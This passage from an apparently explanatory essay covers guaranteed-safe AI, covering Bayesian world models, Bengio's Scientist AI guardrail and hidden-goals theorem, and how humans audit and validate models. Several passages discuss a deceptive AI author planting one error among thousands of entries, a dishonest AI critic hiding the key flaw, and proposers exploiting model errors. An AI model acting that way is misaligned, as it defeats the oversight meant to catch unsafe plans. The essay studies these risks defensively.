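With more training or a larger sample, the estimates should approach the exact posterior. The paper's definition of guaranteed safe AI allows an estimated limit on harm if the estimate converges in this way. This is a much weaker assurance than a proof certificate, because convergence doesn't limit the current error. Suppose a dangerous theory has a weight of 1 in 10,000 and the sample holds 1,000 candidates. The sample has about a 90% chance of missing that theory, and the cautious rule covers only theories in the sample. Searching specifically for harmful theories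 would help, but doing so efficiently is another of the open problems from 2024.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that confident errors become rare with enough training. An example is giving less than a 5% chance to something whose exact posterior probability is above 10%. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions people will ask, and most of the difficulty lies in that assumption. The paper also acknowledges that overconfident answers to rare questions may remain at any finite stage of training. This is a serious gap because a powerful proposer's search tends to find a model's errors.

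More computation only makes the estimate of the posterior more accurate. For the posterior itself to get closer to the truth, the data must be informative and the list of candidate theories must be good.

### Checking the weights against published science

The level 2 test in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* checks how much weight a learned distribution gives to published models, such as the textbook account of the island's generators. If the weight is tiny, an engineer can investigate whether the prior was badly chosen, the search missed the model, or the data contradict the textbook.

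The test is also relevant to the guarantee, which depends on the unknown prior weight of the true theory. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires that weight to be above 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. If a well-supported published model has a lower prior weight, the guarantee would not hold even if that model were exactly right.

The paper does not specify how much credence is enough. A fair test must also add up the weights of different programs that describe the same model. If the system learned from the textbooks, its agreement with them may be little more than copying. And the test can't reveal that a theory is missing if no scientist has thought of it.

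### When every candidate is wrong

The main objection to the approach is that the true theory may not be on the list, and the posterior can still put nearly all its weight on a wrong one. The weights always add up to 1, so when one wrong theory loses weight, others gain it.

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair but is biased under both candidate theories. Suppose the probability of heads is 90% under one theory and 10% under the other. Each head then multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. In 100 tosses, 55 heads and 45 tails is an ordinary result for a fair coin, but it turns even odds into 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the tosses continue for ever, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

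On the island, stress might be as rare as under A but as dangerous as under B. Long records of Normal hours would then shift nearly all the weight to A. Both the average and the cautious rule would give a risk of about 0.0012, when the true risk is 0.0048. The cautious rule fails here because its estimate can't exceed the highest risk under the theories that remain.

The 2024 paper notes that, with independent observations, the posterior's weight moves to the candidate theories closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how much worse they predict the data than the true distribution does. (In the coin example, the two candidates are equally close.) But a theory can be the closest because it predicts ordinary days well and still be badly wrong about blackouts, which are too rare to affect the score much.

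*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to doubts about accuracy by proposing that a world model include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is unreliable. This accounts for uncertainty between candidate theories but not for a cause they all omit. Adding a vague catch-all theory doesn't help much. If the catch-all gave even odds to Normal and Stressed every hour, the islanders' 100 hours would favour B over it by about 10¹⁷ to 1. Statisticians sometimes add an explicit term for the discrepancy between a model and reality, but they need evidence about its size.

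A more ambitious reply, which Bengio and colleagues gave in 2026, is to make the list so broad that it must contain the truth. Their candidates include causal models written as computer programs of any length, and they argue that every known scientific model could be written this way. They still have to assume that a correct model is among the candidates. A broader list makes that assumption more believable, but it makes the 2024 guarantee less useful, because their prior gives exponentially less weight to longer programs. If a correct model needed 1,000 bits more than the simplest rival, its prior weight would be smaller by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the guarantee would require an α so small that almost any theory could block an action.

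Theories that describe only part of the world might avoid this trade-off. The 2024 paper lists bounds for partial theories as an open problem, and infra-Bayesianism has a similar aim, using hypotheses that leave most things unspecified. Partial theories seem the most promising approach, since no engineer has a complete theory of even one island, but they are still a research direction.

### Scientist AI and LawZero in 2026

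Scientist AI is Bengio's plan for putting these ideas into practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a possible safer path than building AI agents that pursue goals. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). A February 2026 declaration by Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The two countries have jointly committed up to 300 million dollars in funding, according to the headline of PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

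The planned predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data separate facts from claims, so the sentence "The Earth is flat" on a web page counts only as evidence that somebody wrote it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

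The 2026 paper's main theorem is about hidden goals. It concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk of harm even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The theorem follows in a few lines if C is assumed to be finite, but it is useful only if the product RC is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that RC is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which training does not reward. For a mental-health chatbot, they imagine 10,000 misjudgements, each with a 1% chance. If these were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative and do not assume independence. One shared mistake,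 such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause thousands of these misjudgements together.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own predictions. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is a separate question, so the objection about missing theories remains unanswered. The paper reports no experiments. It specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but gives no algorithm for it.

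LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the predictor as a way to monitor other companies' AI systems and block harmful actions. It says the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the predictor, though LawZero is now working on such agents. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late to matter. The timing worry is reasonable because the plan is to train the predictor from scratch while the leading companies keep improving their existing models.

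The predictor's explanations may be its most useful feature for someone who has to approve a world model. It can list the statements it used and the probability it assigned to each, so an engineer could see whether a blackout estimate accounted for the shared fuel line. The list would not include beliefs that the network can't express in words.

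## How people audit a model, and what they miss

World models for AI systems are too new for anyone to know how well people audit them. But computer scientists have been proving things about software for decades, and some of those proofs rested on false assumptions that reviewers missed. Those assumptions are a good guide to where auditors of a world model should look first.

### Errors that survived a proof

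Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each prototype had a computer-checked proof, but the researchers still found 16 bugs.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server takes the first half of a request for the whole request and crashes |
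| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashes, the tool reports that the program is correct |
| Specifications | 2 | Nothing in the specification stops a request from taking effect twice |
| Protocols covered by the proofs | 0 | |

Finding no protocol bugs is impressive, because these protocols are notoriously hard to get right and the search took more than eight months. Four comparable systems without proofs had 12 confirmed protocol bugs in a single year, so the proofs seem to have worked where they applied. The other bugs were at the boundary between the proved code and what the developers had only assumed, such as a network that never delivers a message twice. That boundary was a few hundred lines of code, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on.

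IronFleet's specification allowed a request to take effect twice, although its code prevented this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the protection off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not count it as a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they were proving. They then added a comment to the code explaining what the specification left out.

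A proof about Wi-Fi similarly failed to protect people. Under the WPA2 security standard, a phone and a router exchange four messages to agree on a key. Researchers proved in 2005 that an attacker cannot learn this key. In 2016 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of the University of Leuven discovered an attack, later named KRACK, that lets someone read the traffic anyway.

The phone installs the key when the third message arrives, and sends the fourth to confirm. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the router sends the third one again and the phone installs the same key a second time. That resets a counter. The phone encrypts each packet p by combining it with a string of bits k, which depends on the key and the counter, so after the reset it uses the same strings again. With ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, two packets with the same k become

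c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

An attacker who can guess the first packet, which might be a routine request, can now work out the second.

The 2005 proof is still correct, since the attacker never learns the key. But the model left out key installation, so it could not represent a device installing the same key twice. The weakness was in the standard itself, which engineers all over the world had worked with for more than ten years, so even devices that followed it correctly were open to attack.

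HACMS, a DARPA programme, had a much better result. According to Ammann, components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, held up when professional attackers spent a long time trying to break into real vehicles that used them, including a manned helicopter. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes two of the verified components behind this result. seL4 has a proof that rules out whole classes of common bugs and shows that one program can't read or alter another's data without permission. CompCert is a compiler that turns C programs into provably equivalent machine-level code.

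These proofs also had assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor, the compiler, the start-up code and a small amount of hand-written assembly worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler on some processors. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover what an attacker can learn by timing operations. CompCert's proof depends on formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions. None of this work models how a helicopter flies.

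The helicopter project probably succeeded in large part because its world model covered memory and processor instructions, which people had designed, and because the proof went all the way down to the code that ran. The Wi-Fi proof was about an abstract exchange of messages that left out something important the devices did. The helicopter result is therefore good evidence that auditors can get a small model of a digital system right, but only weak evidence about models of grids or diseases.

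Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified program goes wrong only if its developers make two matching mistakes, one in the program and one in the specification or the tools. This is reassuring when the mistakes are accidents, but much less so for a world model, because a proposer that searches through many plans may find one that matches the model's mistake.

### Whether people can read formal models

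The case for explicit world models depends partly on people being able to read them and notice errors. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers from the previous decade that said temporal logic formulas are easy for people to interpret. None of the papers had tested this on anyone but their authors.

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about time. In signal temporal logic, the version they studied, G[0,24](charge ≥ 10) means the battery's charge stays at or above 10% for the next 24 hours, and F[0,24](charge ≥ 80) means it reaches 80% at some point in that time.

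In one study, 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each answered 30 questions about a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. For each question, they had to decide whether a robot that obeyed a given set of rules would always win, whether it might lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the rules. On average they got 45% right. The robot would always win under half of the rule sets, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50%.

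Most of the errors came from approving bad rules. When the rules allowed the robot to lose, people were wrong far more often than right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan, although they needed to consider every plan the rules allowed.

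Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to fix this by making people work through examples. Some of their 55 participants had to draw three routes that obeyed the rules and won before calling a set of rules valid, or one that obeyed the rules and lost before calling it invalid. These participants took about twice as long as a control group and were 66% to 67% accurate, against 62% for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, and guessing would have scored 50%. People who wrongly approved invalid rules had usually drawn correct winning routes. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught.

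In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied a simpler version, linear temporal logic. They began after watching a researcher make a mistake while explaining the notation. Nobody in the audience noticed, even those who knew the notation. The team asked people to translate formulas into English and English into formulas.

| Participants | Errors when reading formulas | Errors when writing them |
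|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the notation | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students from a later year, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose the islanders want the battery to discharge in the next step whenever a generator fails. The correct formula is

G(fault → X discharge),

where X means "in the next step". Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment. If no generator is broken at that moment, every controller satisfies the formula, including one that never discharges the battery. The verifier would then issue a valid certificate for a rule that nobody wanted.

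The formulas were short, and the participants had little time and only small sums of money at stake. A grid engineer who spends weeks on a familiar system should do better. But the experiments were also easier than a real audit, because participants were shown everything that mattered, while an auditor also has to notice what is missing. There seems to be no comparable experiment on whether engineers can find mistakes in a model's dynamics.

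### Reading with help from AI

Kaufman and Murali (2026) ran the newest experiment, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. They showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, a short function and an AI-written statement about what its result must satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct statements as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident either way, and more experienced programmers did no better.

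Plain-English explanations, which language models routinely supply, did not help programmers overall. Some left out part of what the statement required. Programmers who saw these incomplete explanations were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw none, though that gap may be due to chance. They were also more confident, a statistically significant difference.

Suppose 10% of the entries in a draft model are wrong, and an engineer reviews them as accurately as these programmers did. The engineer accepts 74% of the good entries and 51% of the bad ones, so the share of bad entries among those accepted is

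(0.10 × 0.51) / (0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.74) ≈ 0.07.

The review reduced the error rate from 10% to 7%, but also rejected about a quarter of the correct entries. Adding reviewers would help less than one might hope, because there are some mistakes that nearly everybody misses. One incorrect statement in the experiment failed only when an input list contained duplicates, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Three such reviewers working separately would all miss it 73% of the time.

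AI tools have done better at helping people write specifications. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students completed more verification tasks, and worked faster, with an AI tool. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 people gave AI-written specifications good ratings. Those ratings are weak evidence of quality, because the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were confident about statements that were wrong.

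Reviewers can judge code much more accurately when software finds the doubtful cases for them, so that they don't have to work out everything the code might do. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. If the user wants the elements that two lists share, for example, TiCoder might ask whether an item that appears twice in both lists should appear twice in the answer. In a study of 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

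A similar tool could show the islanders a two-second loss of power while a switch resets. Without reading a formula, they could say whether it counts as a blackout, and their answer might change which controllers pass.

### An audit of the island grid

An auditor should look for things the real grid can do that the model leaves out, and for unwanted outcomes that the specification permits. An omission from the model may get someone hurt, while a model that allows too much only makes the analysis too cautious. The opposite is true of the specification, which is dangerous when it allows too much.

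The audit could have five steps.

1. Trace every number to its source. The model assumes that discharging the battery raises the voltage by 2 to 10 volts per step. The auditor asks where those figures came from and learns that the manufacturer measured them on a new battery at 20 degrees. The island's battery is six years old and stands in an unheated shed. This step can find copying errors, wrong units and figures that people have used outside the conditions in which somebody measured them. It cannot find a missing quantity, because a quantity that isn't in the model has no source to trace.

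2. Look at sample histories. A program generates a few dozen possible weeks on the island, and the repair crew goes through them. In one, a generator breaks on Saturday night and is running again within the hour. The crew laughs, because the spare parts come by boat on Tuesdays. The auditor should also ask the crew for incidents they remember and check that the model allows each one, since this is how a missing behaviour would come to light. (A systematic comparison with meter readings is a separate job.) The method works for specifications too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that plots behaviours satisfying a formula. Its authors used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations, and found it useful even for people with a background in logic. Random samples will rarely include a rare failure, however.

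3. Ask for surprising consequences. The auditor asks the verifier whether the island could discharge its battery every hour for ten years, never charge it, and never have a blackout. In the islanders' first table the answer is yes, because discharging leads only to Normal or Stressed from either of those states. That is absurd, and it exposes the missing battery charge without anyone having to notice the gap in the table. The auditor also breaks things on purpose. If the engineers remove the rule that stops the controller from draining the battery and the proof still succeeds, either the model or the specification takes no account of the charge. Finally, the auditor asks the verifier to prove something false, such as 0 = 1. If it succeeds, the model contradicts itself or the software is faulty.

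4. Compare the model with one from a second team. The second team should work from different evidence and not talk to the first. A program then lists every state and command for which the two models allow different outcomes, and the teams explain each difference. This can find one team's oversights and choices that the other team would have made differently. It cannot find a mistake that both teams made.

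5. Write down what the model leaves out, and why. One entry might be "salt on the insulators, because the crew washes them every spring". The list finds no errors by itself, but it lets other people find them. Someone who knows that the crew stopped washing the insulators two years ago can see at once that the entry is out of date. A note that the Wi-Fi model left out when devices install the key would have given engineers an obvious question to ask.

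The third step has the best record. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program at random and checks whether the result still passes verification. In IronFleet, it found passing changes that switched off the protection against duplicates. Finding one took 18 attempts on average in one function and about 8,000 in another, which would be laborious by hand but is practical for a computer. They also proved from IronFleet's specification that a counter could reach any value after a single request to add one. They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write such tests.

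Two separate audits also give a rough idea of how many mistakes remain. Suppose one auditor finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second auditor found half of the errors that the first found, so perhaps the second found half of all errors. That suggests a total of 10 / 0.5 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 are left. The estimate is too low if both auditors find the obvious mistakes and miss the subtle ones, which is likely. An overlap of only one or two errors would be a clear warning that many remain.

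### AI critics of models and specifications

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because only the user knows what they meant. A computer can still measure two things using examples of correct behaviour. A specification is sound on those examples if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, the computer changes each correct result into a wrong one and counts how many of the wrong results the specification rejects:

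completeness = (altered results rejected) / (altered results tried).

In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The automatic check caught this because the specification accepted results with some elements removed. Across all the specifications, the check found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that human reviewers had missed.

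The same measurements would be useful for a world model. A model that allows everything is sound but rejects no altered histories, so its completeness is zero and its safety bounds are vacuous. A model with high completeness that rejects even one real history is more dangerous, because a proof in that model does not cover something the grid has already done. However, both scores depend on the quality of the examples. If nobody has recorded a week with an empty battery, a model that leaves out empty batteries can still score perfectly.

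Language models can suggest examples that people have not thought of, but their judgement is less dependable. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested three models on programs that contained mistakes. Only about a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct. GPT-5.5 wrote valid syntax much more often than the other two, but only around a quarter of all its specifications were correct, slightly more than for the others. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* also gave AI systems solutions to mathematical problems in which the final answer was right but the reasoning contained a trivial flaw. Even leading models, which are very good at solving such problems, could fail badly at noticing the flaw. Someone auditing a world model would often be in the same position, examining a model that gives the right forecasts for the wrong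 reasons.

So people should give little weight to an AI critic's approval. Its objections can be much more useful if it has to back each one with a specific history, such as "the model allows the battery to run for nine hours at full power". A simple program can confirm that the model allows this, and the repair crew can say whether it is possible. A careless critic then wastes people's time but can't make a bad model look good, unless people take its silence as a sign of safety. A dishonest critic could still stay silent about the one flaw that matters, so it should not be the only critic.

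Critics should name specific omissions, because saying only that the model may be incomplete is useless. For example, a critic might point out that the model has no state in which the harbour floods, and that the generators stand two metres above the sea. An engineer can check both claims in an afternoon.

### Whether audits can keep pace

Ammann observes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. No small program can check those parts, so people have to focus on them. Under her plan, tools would expose edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions so that a small human team could steer and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents. ARIA has published no measurements of how well such tools work.

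People would review a large model slowly and unreliably if they had to read every entry. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment took a little over two minutes per statement. At that speed, one person would need about 370 hours to read a model with 10,000 entries, and would miss about half of the mistakes. In a pilot, people began to lose attention after ten statements. Many agents working in parallel could also rewrite the whole model far faster than a person could review it.

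Checking a random sample of a model's entries is likely to reveal careless work but unlikely to catch a single planted error. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 300 will include at least one error about 95% of the time. A reviewer who notices only half of the errors would still find one about 78% of the time, and could then send the whole model back. But if a deceptive author plants a single error among 10,000 entries, the sample has only a 3% chance of including it.

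A better approach is to audit the parts of the model that the proof used. A verifier can report which parts those are, so people could check them after the proof exists and before anyone acts on it. The island's first certificate depended on only two of the table's nine cells, and one of them was wrong. An auditor who had looked at only those two cells, and asked which possible outcomes they left out, would have had a good chance of finding the mistake. Since the proposer's search favours plans that exploit the model's errors, the parts a proof uses are also where those errors are most likely to matter.

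Auditing only the parts of a model that a proof depends on has limits too. A proof about a national grid might depend on most of the model, and each new controller could depend on different parts, requiring a new audit. Auditors would also still have to consider causes missing from the model. Contracts between the parts would reduce the work, since an auditor could often read only a part's assumptions and guarantees. The bugs in the three systems Fonseca and colleagues studied also suggest that these boundaries deserve the closest attention.

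If the auditors still can't keep up, the islanders could keep using the last version of the model that people have audited and accept the agents' changes only as fast as the auditors can examine them. They would lose some of the benefit of fast AI authors, and a competitor might not wait. An old model also becomes less accurate as the grid changes, so the islanders would need to restrict the controller to the parts of the grid that the old model still describes.

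## Testing the model against measurements

An audit draws on what people already know about the grid. Measurements can reveal errors that nobody on the island suspects, so a world model also needs testing against the grid. Babuška and Oden argued in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006) that engineers can check a simulation's mathematics and code with high confidence, and that validating the model is the main obstacle to reliable predictions.

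### Calibrate, predict, and state the range of use

Engineers usually start by calibrating a simulation, which means adjusting its unknown numbers until its output matches some of the measurements. They then use it to predict measurements they kept back. Finally, they state the conditions under which the tests justify using it. The islanders might calibrate their battery model on last year's readings, predict this year's, and approve the model for temperatures between 5 and 25 degrees and charges above 40%, because the records cover only those conditions.

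The people testing the model should decide beforehand how accurate its predictions must be. A voltage model with errors of up to 3 volts is accurate enough for a proof with a 5-volt margin but not for one with a 2-volt margin. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that the most common problem with ecological and environmental models was that nobody had stated the criteria for accepting them.

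The second step is easy to spoil. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) observed in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that groundwater models typically fit the reserved data badly at first, and that modellers then adjust them again. This turns the reserved data into calibration data, so fitting them no longer counts as passing a test.

AI systems that draft models make this problem worse because they can produce new drafts quickly. If each bad draft has a 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent bad drafts passes. The islanders should give the reserved data to someone outside the drafting team, limit the number of attempts, and collect fresh data after a few failures.

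### Precise and wrong

Calibration can also give a misleading answer when nobody has spoiled the data. In 2001, Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that allows for errors in the model itself as well as for unknown parameters. In its simplest form, their equation is

zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here zᵢ is a measurement under conditions xᵢ, and η is the simulation's output with its parameters set to θ. The term εᵢ is random measurement error. The discrepancy δ is the difference that remains between reality and the simulation when the parameters are right. Ordinary calibration leaves δ out, so it treats every mismatch as measurement error.

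*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) describes how Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied the effect of this omission with an imaginary machine. In the simulation, effort x produces work βx. The machine itself loses some work to friction and produces 0.65x / (1 + x/20), so the true value of β, the machine's efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. The table shows the estimates of β from ordinary calibration with measurements at efforts from 0.1 to 4.

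| Number of measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

The true value is three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the third, so adding data reduced the uncertainty around a wrong value. The error also affects predictions for untested conditions. At an effort of 6, the model calibrated with unlimited data predicts 3.39 units of work, but the machine produces 3.00.

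Another of O'Hagan's examples is closer to a safety problem. An object heats up in a hot medium and then cools. After being calibrated with 91 measurements on both sides of the peak, the simulation estimates the highest temperature at 11.85, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The real peak is 12.17. If the object were a battery that must stay below 12.1, the simulation would give a probability of more than 99% that it was safe, even though the real peak is above the limit.

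Putting δ back into the equation only partly helps. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to smooth curves of unknown shape. The lecture slides *Uncertainty quantification* call their method "appealing, but flawed". For the imaginary machine, β was estimated with much less certainty and more data no longer made the estimate worse, but the estimate still missed the true value. Predictions within the range of the measurements were good and improved with more data, but more data did not help outside that range.

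The flaw is that, for any value of β, some curve δ makes the sum match reality exactly, so the measurements determine the sum but not how to divide it between the two terms. Dividing it requires some knowledge of δ, for example that friction losses are zero at zero effort and grow as effort rises. O'Hagan says that predicting beyond the data requires even better knowledge of this kind, and calls that "seriously challenging". A safety proof often depends on such predictions, because operators try to keep the grid out of the states in which blackouts happen.

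### Why agreement with the data is not proof

Oreskes and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. Proof is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where people fix the meaning of every symbol. A model of groundwater or a power grid is open, because its inputs are only partly known, its measurements rest on assumptions of their own, and something outside the model can always interfere.

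Successful predictions don't prove that a model is right. If a model predicts that the voltage at noon will be 212, and it is, the model may still be wrong, because other models may predict 212 too. Two errors may even cancel out. For example, the islanders' model might overstate the battery's capacity and the households' use on a winter night by 50 kilowatt-hours each. Its forecast of the charge left at midnight would be correct all winter. On a summer night, when the households use half as much, the second error would shrink to 25 kilowatt-hours, and the forecast would be 25 kilowatt-hours too high.

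Oreskes and colleagues wrote when the US government was using models to judge whether a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain would be safe for the long term. They point out that an input error too small to notice in the historical record can produce large errors over a much longer period. They think observations can confirm a model to some degree, and that numerous and varied observations confirm it better. But they consider the words "verified" and "validated" misleading, because both suggest that the model is true.

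Rykiel replied that validation shows a model is acceptable for a stated use because it meets stated criteria in a stated context, and that it was never supposed to establish truth. If the context changes, the model needs testing again, but it remains valid for its original use. Philosophers have since developed a similar position. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) argues that people should judge models by their adequacy for particular purposes.

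This is a good reply for most engineering. A weather model can help a harbour master without being true, and Rykiel accepts that a model with the wrong mechanisms can make good predictions. But a safety proof is unusually demanding, because its model must include everything harmful that the grid could do under any plan the verifier might approve, even plans that nobody has tried. Such a model would have to be right about a great many unobserved events, so the objection from Oreskes and colleagues applies almost fully.

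### Conformance testing

A sound model only has to allow whatever happens, and a single measurement can show that it doesn't. Conformance testing checks whether recorded behaviour is among the behaviours the model allows. In the islanders' model, discharging a charged battery raises the voltage by 2 to 10 volts per step. If the voltage rises only from 204 to 205 volts in a logged discharge step, the engineers must widen the range or find a cause that the model leaves out.

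Software can do the widening. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) starts from an existing model and adds uncertain disturbances to it. A program then looks for disturbance ranges that keep the predicted sets as small as possible while ensuring that those sets still cover every recorded run. The paper distinguishes three standards, from weakest to strictest.

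| Standard | What must match the recording | A rule it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each reading taken separately | The voltage never falls below 200 |
| Trace conformance | The whole sequence of readings | Every dip ends within ten minutes |
| Simulation conformance | The readings and the internal state at every step | The battery's true charge never falls below 10% |

The first two standards differ when readings are connected over time. For example, a voltmeter might always read 3 volts too high or always read 3 volts too low, and nobody knows which. The model allows either error at any moment. A recording with one high reading and then one low reading would meet the first standard but fail the second, because no such meter could produce it. In tests, models that Lützow and colleagues had fitted only to the first standard could not reproduce any new sequence as a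 whole. The strictest standard requires measurements of the internal state and usually a more conservative model.

This method comes with a statistical guarantee. If the program adjusts d ranges to fit n independent runs, people can be confident that at least a share 1 − ε of new runs will stay inside the model. That confidence is at least

1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

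where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With five ranges and 500 runs, the model covers at least 95% of new runs with a confidence above 99.9999%. Covering 98% with the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. Lützow and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated pendulum that was 5% longer than the one in their model. Coverage fell below the guaranteed level in 5 of 2,400 trials, and the theory allowed up to 24.

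A model that covers 95% of runs may still miss one run in 20, and a safety proof based on the model does not apply to those runs.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tested a car brake on a test bench in eight conditions, including hot, wet and corroded. No single conventional model fitted all the conditions well. A model with uncertainty ranges, fitted to six of the tests, also enclosed the results of the other two. This is encouraging, but the test was small. If each of the model's six uncertain quantities has one adjustable range, the formula for average coverage, 1 − d/(n + 1), guarantees only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. The researchers say a useful guarantee would require considerably more tests, with more varied inputs.

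They also trained a neural network to simulate the brake's hydraulic unit, which they treated as a black box. The network predicted the pressure in the brake, and they added uncertainty ranges to its predictions. This is a sensible way to use a network that nobody can interpret, because the ranges can cover its errors on the recorded tests. But all eight tests used the same commanded pressure of 54 bar, so the network could match every recording closely and still be badly wrong about gentle braking. A world model learned from the islanders' records would have the same weakness for any command the operators never gave.

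### What a record without blackouts can show

Blackouts are rare, which makes them hard to test for. If the chance of a blackout in each Stressed hour is p, and the hours are independent, the chance of n such hours without a blackout is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out values of p above some limit with 95% confidence, the engineers need enough hours to make this chance at most 5% at the limit:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

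For a limit of 0.01, this gives 299 Stressed hours without a blackout. The conformance formula gives the same answer when only one range is adjustable. If one blackout happens during the test, the engineers need 473 hours. For a limit of one in a million, they would need about three million Stressed hours with no blackouts, or roughly 340 years of continuous stress. If the grid is Stressed for one hour in 20, collecting those hours would take about 6,800 years.

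*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and concludes that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing that test without a failure, and reaching 95% confidence takes three million miles without one. The paper adds that its inference would fail if other drivers became more aggressive once they were used to such cars.

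The engineers could speed up the test by switching off a generator on purpose to create more Stressed hours. But a planned outage at noon with the repair crew standing by isn't much like an outage during a storm at night.

Another approach is to test the parts separately. About 3,000 trouble-free hours can show that a generator fails in at most one hour in 1,000. If two such generators fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is at most one in a million. Showing this by testing the pair together would take about three million hours. The shorter test relies entirely on independence, which it doesn't check, and one lockdown or dirty fuel line could make both generators fail together. Every very small probability in a world model depends on assumptions of this kind, because nobody could have measured it directly.

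### When a proposer chooses what to test

Most tests measure a model's average accuracy, which is weak protection against a proposer that searches for plans.

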